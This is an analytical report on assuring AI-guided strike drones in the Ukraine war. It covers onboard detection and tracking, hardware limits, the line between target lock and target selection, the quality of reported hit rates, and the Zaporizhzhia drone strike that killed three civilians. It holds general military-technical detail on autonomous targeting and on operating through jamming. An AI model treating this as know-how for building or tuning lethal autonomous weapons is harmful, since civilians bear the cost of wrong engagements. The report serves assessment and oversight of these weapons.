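# Assuring the behavior of autonomous weapons that run small AI models on board

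## What are these weapons, and what does it mean to assure them?

A strike drone is an unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead. Many of the cheap ones now carry a small neural network, a program trained on examples rather than built from hand-written rules. The network runs on board and processes images from the drone's camera. In some weapons it guides the drone when satellite navigation fails. In others it tracks a target that a soldier has chosen, or chooses the target itself. These weapons include loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it, and first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot flies using a video feed.

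Jamming is the main reason for the software. Russian units surround valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut radio links within about 200 to 300 meters, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on interviews with dozens of officials and manufacturers. A drone that can finish its flight without the link has a much better chance of reaching its target than a manually flown one, which tends to fail in the last seconds.

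In this report, a small model is a neural network compact enough to run in real time on a computer that the weapon carries. It has millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while the large AI systems in the news have billions. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers deliberately chose small models because they fit on inexpensive chips and developers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. Lawmakers and AI companies have aimed most of their safety rules at the largest general-purpose models, so it remains unclear who checks the small ones and how.

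### One flight, from launch to impact

Ukrainian units send mid-range fixed-wing drones such as the Hornet against trucks and fuel tankers far behind Russian lines. An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps told Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, that a mission starts with a section of road and a priority set by intelligence staff, such as a type of vehicle with a type of cargo. Planning software draws the route based on terrain, radar blind spots and the estimated reach of air defenses, according to a ministry briefing reported by Konyk (2026) in *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*. People do far more of the planning for the longest strikes. One operator told CSIS of a 15-to-20-page plan that sets out the mission minute by minute.

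After launch, an operator flies the drone. Onboard software takes over navigation and targeting only when the drone reaches a designated grid square, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, which draws on the same ministry's account. Satellite positioning may be useless by then, because jammers block the signal and spoofers replace it with a false one. The drone therefore relies on visual navigation, using satellite pictures of the area stored on its computer. The software picks out roads, rivers and other landmarks in the camera image and finds the same pattern in the stored pictures to work out the drone's position. Between matches, it can estimate movement from how the image shifts from one frame to the next, a technique called visual odometry. Small errors in these estimates add up until the next good match corrects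 them.

All of this works only over ground with visible features. CSIS reports that the American company Skydio could at first use its camera-based navigation only below 30 meters, because the software found too few features from higher up; better methods and more data raised the ceiling to 300 meters. A wrong position estimate can lose the drone or, worse, lead it to attack outside the area a commander has set, such as one stretch of road.

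Over the target area, the camera feed goes to a detector, a model that marks objects in an image and gives each a class and a confidence score. Designs differ in who picks the target. With target lock, a human picks it and the weapon follows it to impact. CSIS watched a demonstration by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law in which the pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch. A red square closed around the truck and the software took control, with one algorithm following the truck while another flew the drone. With target selection, the weapon picks which object to strike. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gives the example, in Konyk's report, of an air defense site where the software identifies the launcher or radar and designates the target automatically. The ministry's *Middle-strike operations* also describes drones that scan the terrain and identify targets independently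 in the final kilometers.

Terminal guidance, the automatic steering up to impact, works the same way in both cases. A tracker, software that follows one chosen object from frame to frame, locates the target in the image, and the flight software adjusts course to meet it. The pilot of a drone with VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, can still adjust the aim point slightly while the link works. Operators told CSIS that the drone will probably hit a tank but may miss its weak spot.

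A one-way drone carries its warhead into the target, so detonation needs no AI. The last human decision comes earlier. With target lock, it comes when the operator flips the switch, and with target selection, it can come as early as the order to send the drone into the area. After that, only a command sent over a working link or a safeguard already built into the software can stop the strike.

### How a picture becomes a class and a score

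A detector receives an image as a grid of numbers. Its first layers turn the grid into maps of simple features such as edges and textures, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. The last part, the head, outputs a list of boxes, each with a score for every class the model has learned. "Truck, 0.83" means that the truck class scored highest for that box, at 0.83. The model learns to produce these scores from thousands of images that people have labeled. Training adjusts the model's parameters until labeled trucks score high as trucks and low as everything else.

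Anyone judging such a weapon can't assume that a score of 0.83 means an 83 percent chance of being right. The two may be close on pictures like the training pictures, but somebody has to check that, and then check again under the conditions of use. The model can also only answer from its list of labels. CSIS reports that the Ukrainian ZIR targeting kit recognizes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, among other things. Those categories are based on appearance, while the law of war protects people and objects largely for what they are doing or what purpose they serve. A vehicle labeled "truck" could be carrying shells or flour. The intelligence staff in the Azov officer's account do care about cargo, but an overhead camera often won't show what it is.

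The software then drops every box that scores below a set threshold. As an invented example, suppose a road carries 20 military trucks and 200 civilian vehicles. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 18 of the military trucks and 10 of the civilian vehicles. With the same model and a threshold of 0.8, it flags 13 military trucks and 2 civilian vehicles, so false alarms fall from 10 to 2 but missed targets rise from 2 to 7. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, which would take a better model or an easier scene.

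If the same detector, still set at 0.8, is used over a road with 2 military trucks and 200 civilian vehicles, it will flag on average about one of the trucks and two of the civilian vehicles, so most of its flags will be wrong. A tester who reports only the share of correct flags is therefore giving a figure that depends on the traffic as much as on the weapon.

The consequences of an error depend on the step that follows it. If a pilot looks at every flag before locking on, a false alarm wastes a moment of the pilot's time. If the software selects the target, it can lead to a wrong engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that the commander did not intend to attack or that the law protects. A detection threshold that suits one of these modes can therefore be reckless to use in the other.

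Published accuracy figures need the same care. In *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring*, Ye and Kyrkou (2026) trained and tested a range of detectors on two collections of drone images. They used mean average precision, a measure that runs to 100 and is higher when a model finds more objects with fewer false alarms across all thresholds. One medium-sized design scored 94.3 on trucks seen from straight above on roads in Cyprus, but 45.9 on trucks in varied street scenes from 14 Chinese cities. This was civilian traffic research, and nobody was trying to hide from the camera.

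### Following the target between detections

A detector processes each video frame separately, while a tracker follows the target from one frame to the next. Target lock relies mostly on the tracker. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) explains that image-recognition software stores the target's appearance and finds it again as it moves. A simple tracker of this kind follows a patch of the image without recognizing it as, for example, a truck. If something else gradually fills the patch, the tracker follows that instead.

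Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *SDG-Track*, using a ground camera that follows small drones in flight. Cloud edges could gradually pull their fast tracker off the drone, so they had a large, accurate but slow detector correct it several times a second. Running the large detector on every frame gave 6.1 frames per second and placed the target's center correctly in 91.5 percent of frames. A small detector ran at 22.6 frames per second but placed the center correctly in only 41.2 percent. The large detector and the tracker together reached 35.1 frames per second and 88.9 percent.

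Corrections came about 150 milliseconds apart, and a truck at 80 km/h travels more than three meters in that time. When the target disappeared, the software searched for it by color, size, shape and last position, and accepted any candidate that scored above 0.4. A weapon that searches this way after smoke or a treeline has hidden its target is, to a small extent, selecting a target itself. A reviewer should ask whether a weapon does this and at what threshold.

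### What the onboard computer allows

Edge hardware, the low-power computer on the weapon, limits all this. Most published measurements use NVIDIA's Jetson boards. CSIS found them in a German reconnaissance drone flying in Ukraine, and the Institute for the Study of War reports one in a Russian swarm drone. NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin* page rates the 8-gigabyte version of the small Orin Nano at 67 trillion operations per second and the fastest board in the range at 275 trillion. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) lists that Nano at 7 to 15 watts and the AGX Orin, which has 64 gigabytes of memory, at 15 to 60 watts.

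Ye and Kyrkou ran three sizes of one detector family on the Orin NX, a mid-range board, under different power limits. Accuracy here is mean average precision on the Chinese street scenes.

| Detector size | Parameters | Accuracy | Frames per second at 10 W | Frames per second at 40 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 2.6 million | 37.6 | 43.7 | 93.5 |
| Small | 9.4 million | 41.6 | 24.5 | 62.9 |
| Medium | 20.0 million | 46.3 | 11.5 | 29.5 |

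So at 10 watts a designer gives up about three quarters of the frame rate for nine points of accuracy. Whether the slower version is fast enough depends on the drone's speed. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) puts the usual minimum at 20 frames per second for drones that fly below 30 km/h, and its own detector reaches 24.3 frames per second on an Orin Nano at 11.4 watts. Strike drones may need a higher frame rate, because they chase trucks that drive much faster than 30 km/h.

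Processing images at higher resolution takes even more computing resources than running a larger model. A target 10 pixels wide in a full high-definition frame shrinks to about 3 pixels when the software scales the image down to the usual input size, and Wen and colleagues argue that no detector can find a target that small. Keeping the full image slowed their large detector from 49.2 frames per second to 6.7, and the largest model in the family no longer fit in 8 gigabytes of memory. The designer's choice of resolution therefore effectively determines how far away the weapon can recognize anything.

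Frame rate also doesn't show how long each frame takes to process. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) describes a fruit-counting system that handled more than 30 frames per second on 8 to 10 watts. Its stages worked on different frames at once, so it could keep up that rate even though each frame took longer than a thirtieth of a second to pass through. A weapon that processes images this way steers by a slightly old picture.

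The effect of heat is harder to estimate. A chip that gets too hot slows itself down, which lowers the frame rate. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) records a rise of at most 6.2 °C for small detectors on an older Jetson, well short of that point. The tasks were lane following and object detection, and a chip in a closed housing on a drone in July is surely harder to keep cool. Power may matter less than the tables suggest, at least on quadcopters, because the motors draw far more than 10 watts. On a short flight, weight and price are probably tighter limits.

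These figures may well overstate what the cheapest weapons can do. The Fourth Law's module costs about $50 to $100, including the camera, so its computer is very likely less powerful than the boards in the benchmarks. The benchmark results also vary. Wen and colleagues got 120.6 frames per second from the nano detector on a weaker board than Ye and Kyrkou's, after converting the detector to a faster format. Compression of that kind can also change which objects a model recognizes, so a tester needs results from the converted model on the weapon's actual computer.

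### Target lock is not target selection

Most of the legal debate is about who picks the target. The usual starting point is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) shows that the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many scholars use much the same definition, but argues that it is too broad to be useful without refinement because it includes landmines.

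Target lock falls outside the definition. The Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, and it expressly allows such a weapon to track and home in on them by itself. The operator may also select a group, but it must be a particular group, such as a given column of tanks, and not just any tank of a certain model. An order to hit whatever fuel tankers appear on a road tonight therefore leaves target selection to the weapon, however carefully a human wrote the order.

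The Fourth Law's current FPV system is clearly on the lock side. An operator designates a target from up to 1,000 meters away, and the drone completes the strike without a link. A human still finds the target, as DroneXL (2026) stresses. But a civilian car could pull alongside the target after the lock, since a drone at 100 km/h needs 36 seconds to cover a kilometer. The operator's judgment is also limited by the quality of the video at the moment of the lock.

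The Hornet, as Azov uses it, is a harder case. The officer told Altman that "technically men can be out of this loop", because the software can recognize a type of target and engage it on its own, but unit policy reserves the decision for the operator. The drone would still count as autonomous under the US directive, which defines autonomy by what a weapon can do and includes weapons that can operate either with or without an operator's decision. The operator's role in Azov's strikes depends on a policy that a commander could change without modifying the drone.

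*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes another mixed type, in which a piloted drone falls back on autonomy if its link fails. If the pilot had already locked on to a target, the drone carries out the pilot's choice. If not, and the fallback goes on to search for targets, the drone starts selecting targets itself when nobody can watch it.

### Weapons that chose targets before neural networks

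Weapons could find targets on their own before they used AI. Wood and colleagues point to the American Shrike and the Israeli Harpy, which home in on radar transmitters, and to anti-tank and anti-ship missiles that choose among several vehicles or vessels. Commanders controlled such weapons largely by limiting where and when the weapons searched. The US directive still describes this method for homing munitions, in which crews use tactics that make it likely that only the intended targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

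A trained model weakens that arrangement in three ways. First, engineers wrote the old selection rule themselves, such as a band of radar frequencies, and a reviewer could read it. Nobody can read a trained model's rule from its several million parameters, so testers have to infer it from the model's behavior. Second, the old rule picked out air defense radars, which few civilians own and which emit an identifiable signal. A trained model may have to pick out trucks or people, which are everywhere. Third, the rule now changes whenever the model is retrained. CSIS describes Ukrainian teams that retrain their models frequently as decoys and camouflage change. After each retraining, the earlier test results describe a slightly different weapon.

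Trained models may also have advantages. A missile that homes on radio emissions cannot detect a bus parked next to the transmitter, but a detector trained to recognize buses might. Ukraine's ministry says its software can tell decoys from real equipment by shape, surface and engine heat, but gives no error rates.

The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises more than 800,000 frames of target images for training. Wood and colleagues point out that this is less than ten hours of film, though they partly concede that the comparison is a little unfair, because carefully chosen stills vary more than film does. A frame count can't show whether the training is enough, because that depends on whether the frames cover the places, seasons and bystanders that the missile will meet.

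### What assurance has to show

Assurance is an argument, backed by evidence, that the weapon will behave within stated limits in its operating conditions. These conditions are the stated range of terrain, weather, light, targets, civilian presence and enemy interference in which its users intend it to work. A claim such as "the weapon is 90 percent accurate" is meaningless without them. The US directive calls for "sufficient confidence", which is less than proof, and requires senior officials to give an extra approval for some autonomous weapons.

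The argument contains three claims, and evidence for one does little for the others.

One claim is that the weapon works, meaning that it usually hits a valid target in its operating conditions. This is the easy claim to test. Trial crews set out targets, fly the drone and count the hits. A decent weapon hits often, so a moderate number of flights gives a fair estimate of its hit rate.

One claim to assure is that the weapon does not strike what it should not. A hit-rate trial provides little evidence for this, because every run presents the drone with a valid target, and a weapon that dived at any vehicle could pass. The evidence has to come from scenes with civilian traffic, look-alikes and wrecks, including scenes in which the right action is to attack nothing. Wrongful strikes should be rare, so finding them takes far more trials. Developers cannot solve the problem by building a weapon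 that never attacks, and the US directive rules out that reading of its requirement to minimize failures.

An assured weapon stays within its limits when something breaks. The directive counts jamming, spoofing, decoys and operator mistakes as causes of failure alongside faulty code, which is sensible because in war an enemy is trying to cause them. Testers therefore have to cut the link, cover the lens and feed in a false position on purpose, then record what the drone does. The directive calls for a weapon that cannot finish its attack within its time and area limits to end the attack or ask the operator. Under jamming it cannot ask, so it has to end the attack on its own.

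Commercial designs, by contrast, often keep the drone flying through jamming. VGI-9 has a cruise mode that an operator can switch on when interference starts, and it holds the drone's height, speed and direction. This supports the first claim, and CSIS reports that it significantly increases the chance of success. For the third claim, a reviewer would have to ask what ends the flight if the link never comes back.

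## How well do they hit their targets in the war in Ukraine?

Most of the public evidence from the war is about hit rates, which belong to the easy part of an assurance argument. Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers have reported many success figures for AI-guided drones, most of them impressive. But they seldom say how many drones flew, what the targets were, or how a human pilot would have done on the same missions, so the figures are hard to use. The number of these weapons in use is easier to establish.

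### From a failed start to mass use

Lock-on drones started badly. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian developer Twist Robotics, says they were first used on a large scale in March 2024 and that interest fell sharply in June, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. A company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, so units set them up poorly, the guidance didn't work, and soldiers stopped paying for it. CSIS found that 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones purchased in 2024 were AI-enhanced, or about half a percent. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, cautioned in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* that the true total may be much higher.

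In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged, with good reason, that the AI revolution had not arrived and that neither army was using drones with onboard AI at scale. It cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and still called the technology "raw". Machine vision could not recognize targets at 500 meters through the cameras on first-person-view drones, and it had trouble following moving targets. Both armies were instead focusing on fiber-optic drones, which trail a cable that jammers cannot affect.

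Adoption then sped up. In September 2025, the large drone maker Vyriy and The Fourth Law, the company behind the lock-on module TFL-1, began mass-producing a first-person-view drone with the module as standard (Litnarovych, *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*). Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law, expected most frontline drones to carry similar guidance within six to nine months, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. By November, there were dozens of Ukrainian lock-on systems, some of them in thousands of drones, according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025).

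Thousands is still a small share of Ukraine's production of first-person-view drones, which had reached 4.5 million a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. A Pentagon official quoted in NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* (2026) expects 6 to 7 million in 2026. It isn't clear whether Azhnyuk's forecast came true, but the advertised range has grown. In July 2025 the onboard computer took over for the last 500 meters. A year later, DroneXL reports, the company was advertising a lock from 1,000 meters on a vehicle driving at 80 km/h.

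The best adoption figure is for the American-made Hornet. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in the three months before September 2026, or about 110 a day, most with AI guidance, according to a defense source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). That is as many in one quarter as all the AI-enhanced drones that CSIS found for 2024. But the figure comes from a single unnamed source, who said the targets were "inside Russia", while most other accounts describe the Hornet attacking trucks in occupied Ukraine. The figure is probably right about the scale but shouldn't be relied on for more than that.

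*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes the same sequence, with large-scale AI targeting reaching first-person-view drones in 2025 and mid-range drones in 2026. The institute's judgment about target lock was out of date within about a year, but its judgment about target selection has held up better. The institute counted a drone as fully AI-enabled only if it could tell targets apart by itself, and treated lock-on as simpler. By that standard, much of the growth in 2026 doesn't count. The Hornet marks and ranks vehicles, but in the strikes that UNITED24 Media describes, an operator approves the target.

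### What Russia has fielded

Russia also had trouble with the machine vision it put on its Lancet-3 loitering munition in 2023. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armored vehicle, swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light drone with target lock. A Russian industry source has also described an add-on that gives ordinary radio-controlled drones target lock, according to DefenseMirror's *Russia Develops AI Target-Locking Drone Tech Resistant to Electronic Warfare*.

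Russia's V2U drone goes further, searching for and selecting targets by itself, according to Ukraine's military intelligence service (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). The Institute for the Study of War describes what seems to be the same drone flying in groups of two to six, with no operator to authorize the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day in May 2025. These reports are somewhat at odds with the institute's verdict of the following week, though the institute treated the launches as tests, and most of the information came from Ukrainians who had watched the drones or taken apart the wrecks.

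A cheaper Russian drone, the Molniya, has since been found with a camera and an NVIDIA minicomputer but no antenna, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. It is harder to establish how the drone chose its target, and the case for that depends on Ukrainian experts' reading of its code. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes Russia's overall movement toward autonomous decisions as incremental. How often any of these weapons hit their targets is unknown.

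### The trials in Crimea

Ukraine's official position is that a human must make any decision to strike, but it has tested a drone that leaves the decision to software. Mykhailo Fedorov, the recently dismissed defense minister, said in an interview for *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) that the drone chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine has tested it in strikes in occupied Crimea but has not mass-produced it.

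Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, has made a similar claim about a test in which drones had full authority to select, strike and kill. Kyiv has not confirmed it and probably won't, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Fedorov is the better source because he ran the ministry until recently, but he has a personal interest, since he named this weapon among the technologies he might work on in the private sector.

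Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from the Crimean trials. That is weak evidence that nobody died, since few outside observers can work in occupied Crimea. The published interview doesn't include the number of flights, a list of targets or a hit rate. The trials show that Ukraine has used target selection in real strikes, but testers can't yet use them to judge how well it works.

### Where the success rates come from

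The most quoted figure is from CSIS, which reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. CSIS describes this as "three to four times more likely to succeed", but the gain could be larger by its own ranges, since an increase from 10 to 70 percent is sevenfold and one from 20 to 80 percent is fourfold. CSIS adds that one or two drones can now achieve what previously took eight or nine. This may well be the same estimate in another form, because at a 12 percent hit rate, one hit takes eight or nine drones on average.

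If half of the drones that Ukraine bought in 2025 had the guidance, and it made them hit four times as often, the whole fleet would get two and a half times as many hits. Breaking Defense was wrong to claim that killing power would "easily" rise twelvefold.

The makers' claims have also become stronger when repeated. Smith (2026) reports in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* that The Fourth Law and a partner advertise a drone with the TFL-1 module as 2 to 4 times more effective. In the headline of *FPV at the price of a smartphone*, RazomUA claims that another drone with the same module hits "4 times more accurately". The headline gives only the top of the range and replaces effectiveness with accuracy. A drone that keeps flying through jamming is more effective even if its aim is no better.

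TFL-1 also has the most useful figures, because the same module was used in both trials and combat. All ten early trial launches hit, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. The Nemesis brigade then bought 100 modules and reported about 50 percent success in the first 20 combat uses. Twenty uses is a small sample, but one would expect roughly this large a drop when a weapon moves from trials to combat.

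The 50 percent figure is hard to judge because UAS Vision doesn't say how often the brigade succeeded without the module. Frontline operators told CSIS that cheap first-person-view drones typically succeed on 10 to 15 percent of missions, and that highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50 percent. The module would therefore be a large improvement over the typical success rate, but it might not improve on what the best pilots already achieve.

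The 80 percent hit rate cited for guidance software from NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, was a forecast. According to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, an unnamed official told Reuters in 2024 that manual hit rates had fallen to 30 to 50 percent and that the new drones could reach 80 percent if they succeeded.

### Who counts, and what they count

Units keep their own counts of the targets they hit. In January 2026, the press service of the same Nemesis brigade announced that the brigade had "destroyed or hit" more than 4,200 targets since early December, including over 1,300 soldiers and about 200 vehicles, according to ArmyInform's *Over 4,200 targets in half a winter* (2026). Nobody can calculate a hit rate from these figures without the number of sorties.

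The same problem affects the strongest claim for the Hornet. Okunev spent several days with a special forces crew and reports in *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (2026) that commanders credit the drone with up to ten times as many successful strikes in some areas. Launching more drones would raise that count even if the software were no better, and the crew was launching one after another from five in the morning. The unit's deputy commander for drones, who goes by Chicago, also credited better tactics, experience and intelligence, and said that both sides in the war inflate their successes.

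Outside counts are lower. RSIS (2026) cites 130 analyst-assessed strikes by mid-range drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. This count doesn't give a reliable hit rate. It equals 4 percent of the roughly 3,300 Hornets that Ukraine used in an average month of the summer, but the months differ, Hornets also attack other things, and analysts can assess only the strikes that leave some public trace. Another analyst estimated that strikes hit at most 1 to 5 percent of the vehicles on key roads, according to Events in Ukraine. That estimate helps in judging whether the campaign can starve the front of supplies, but it is little evidence of whether a given drone works.

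Sources also define a "hit" differently. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect drones with autonomous navigation to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point on the target. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, used a much stricter definition. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for six months on a first-person-view drone team in the Donbas, counted a hit only if the drone reached the intended target, identified it correctly, struck it and exploded. By that standard, 43 percent of the team's sorties succeeded. In about another 10 percent, the drone struck the target but the warhead failed. Counting those as hits would raise the rate to about 53 percent.

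A hit does not always destroy the target. Western analysts have estimated that it takes up to 100 first-person-view drones to destroy a tank, but a Ukrainian drone officer told Janes (2025) that the real number was up to 10.

### How a fourfold improvement shrinks

Jajcay's success rate of 43 percent leaves out missions the team declined because of weather, technical faults or interference. Including them lowers the rate to between 20 and 30 percent. This makes the team a good baseline for a worked example.

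In round numbers, suppose commanders request 170 missions. The team declines 70, flies 100 and hits the target 43 times. As an invented comparison, suppose lock-on drones fly the same 100 missions and hit 80 times, a rate at the top of the CSIS range.

| Manual success rate | AI success rate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (CSIS, low end) | 80% of missions flown | 8.0 times |
| 20% (CSIS, high end) | 80% of missions flown | 4.0 times |
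| 43% of missions flown (Jajcay) | 80% of missions flown | 1.9 times |
| 25% of missions requested (Jajcay) | 80% of missions flown | 3.2 times |
| 25% of missions requested (Jajcay) | 47% of missions requested | 1.9 times |

The AI drones perform identically in every row. The 3.2 is a mistake because it counts declined missions against the manual drones but not against the AI ones. Someone could make this mistake honestly, since soldiers may remember every request that didn't lead to a flight, while a manufacturer's log starts at takeoff.

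Leaving out declined missions can also hide a benefit. Suppose the new drones allow the team to accept 40 of the 70 missions it used to turn down, and it hits the target in 20 of them. The team now has 100 hits from 140 flights, so its success rate per flight has fallen from 80 to 71 percent even though it hits 20 more targets. A buyer who looked only at that rate would conclude that the new drones were worse.

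Jajcay's team succeeded on 43 percent of its sorties, so no software could have made it four times as successful per flight, which would be 172 percent. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of its sorties. If lock-on had turned all of those into successes, the rate would have risen to 74 percent, or 1.7 times the original. It would have saved fewer, because a pilot has to see the target before locking on, and jammers bring down some drones before then. Lock-on might have made up part of that shortfall by preventing pilots' misses.

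The baseline also changes over time. Axe argues that Jajcay was right when he served but that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. The head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology accelerator, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. If so, a before-and-after comparison would be unfair to the AI drones, which face today's defenses. In a fair test, one unit would fly drones with and without AI guidance in the same weeks against the same sort of target, and record every request. Ukrainian units may well have such data, but the figures in circulation are mostly estimates from interviews and sellers' claims.

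### Did the AI drones get easier targets?

The drones often hit their targets. The Azov officer who described the supply-road campaign to Altman said that the campaign strikes where cargo is most concentrated and least protected. Russia has too much ground to cover far behind the front. The officer estimated that electronic warfare makes up only about a tenth of the overall effort against drones, whereas Jajcay's team lost almost a third of its flights to jamming alone. Some of the Hornet's success therefore surely comes from the choice of road.

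Users at the front were less impressed, at least in 2025. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told Euromaidan Press that trees confuse the software and that it can mistake puddles with a metallic shine for vehicles. In one operation, Volkov's team switched on the AI only after the first hit, and Volkov found it most useful when the target was already burning and clearly visible. Human pilots need the least help with such targets. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads a Ukrainian organization that supports drone units, said AI targeting worked best on fixed, valuable targets such as radars, 40 to 120 kilometers away.

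The net bias could favor either kind of drone. The vast majority of Jajcay's manual sorties were also against targets that another weapon had already struck, and some crews save the guidance for difficult strikes. A pilot told Pavlov and Hunder that a 20-kilometer strike on what looked like a Russian tank would have been impossible without guidance. Nobody can correct for the bias without knowing which targets each kind of drone flew against.

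### Hitting the wrong thing still counts as a hit

Most tallies count a hit when a drone reaches the object it was following, whatever that object turns out to be. Even a perfect log of sorties would therefore leave out what matters most to a lawyer, which is whether the target was correctly identified. Jajcay's definition is unusual in requiring this. The pilot who spoke to Pavlov and Hunder said that the guidance system has a memory of motorcycles, cars and so on, and that if the pilot's aim point is off the car, the software moves it onto the car. This must raise the hit rate. Where two cars are close together, the software may also pick one of them, and either would count as a hit.

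So the errors that worry a tester can be counted as successes. If a drone strikes a civilian van that it mistook for a military one, the strike counts as a hit, whereas mistaking a puddle for a truck counts as a miss. The Russian drone that killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 may have struck the kind of object its makers had trained it to find.

A higher hit rate makes such mistakes more harmful. Suppose that 5 of every 100 vehicles that a unit's drones lock onto are civilian. The unit would strike one of them at a hit rate of 20 percent and four at 80 percent.

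## What has gone wrong when they were used?

The only evidence of how these weapons fail comes from individual cases, few of which are well documented. The best documented is a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and even there investigators had to infer the most important step, the choice of target.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On the morning of July 6, 2026, about half a dozen Russian drones flew toward Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine about 14 kilometers from the front. They were Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing drones that look like model airplanes. One was heading for a gas station when it crashed into a wall and exploded, as Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. It had failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, and people were sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson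 Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). By that evening, officials had also counted nine injured.

Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once it got close, its software was to choose the exact target by itself, most likely the station's propane tanks, which it had learned to recognize in training.

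Russia had been testing AI-guided Molniyas since May and had tried self-targeting on the V2U for several months before that, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). Three days before the deaths, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defense minister, reported that a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna had struck a Ukrainian facility.

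### What investigators saw and what they inferred

Investigators found NVIDIA Jetson Orin computers and no antennas in the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that struck the city. Air defense crews picked up no radio transmissions from the group. Each of these observations has a more ordinary explanation. For example, DroneXL points out that a drone without an antenna can fly to preset coordinates using a type of autopilot that has existed for decades.

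DroneXL adds that such a drone would not need a Jetson. That is true of the old autopilots, but a drone with visual navigation also needs this kind of computer, and the officials found stored terrain images that serve that purpose. A Molniya that navigated by camera and then dived at a preset point would have left the same wreckage.

The recognition code is much better evidence. The computer was unencrypted, and officials said they could read which types of object the drone was trained to recognize and attack, including propane tanks. A drone doesn't need a list of target types to navigate, so the code makes it likely that the Russians built this one to pick its own target, or at least to find a chosen type of object without help.

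It is weaker evidence that the software picked a target on July 6. Software can be on board but switched off, and DroneXL reports that in some V2U flights a human chose the objective and the drone handled only the last stretch. Nobody has published a flight log that could settle the matter, such as saved camera frames with the detector's boxes and scores, or a record of when the drone stopped navigating and began its attack. The officials said "most likely" propane tanks, so they probably didn't have such a log either.

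Outsiders have confirmed less than the headlines imply. Officials showed reporters the debris of two other Molniyas, which had failed to explode, and NVIDIA confirmed from the reporters' photographs that the computers on board were Jetson Orins. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The account of the code comes only from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with the drone's makers. They have no obvious reason to invent a list of targets, and an independent laboratory could check the list if Ukraine handed over a copy of the memory.

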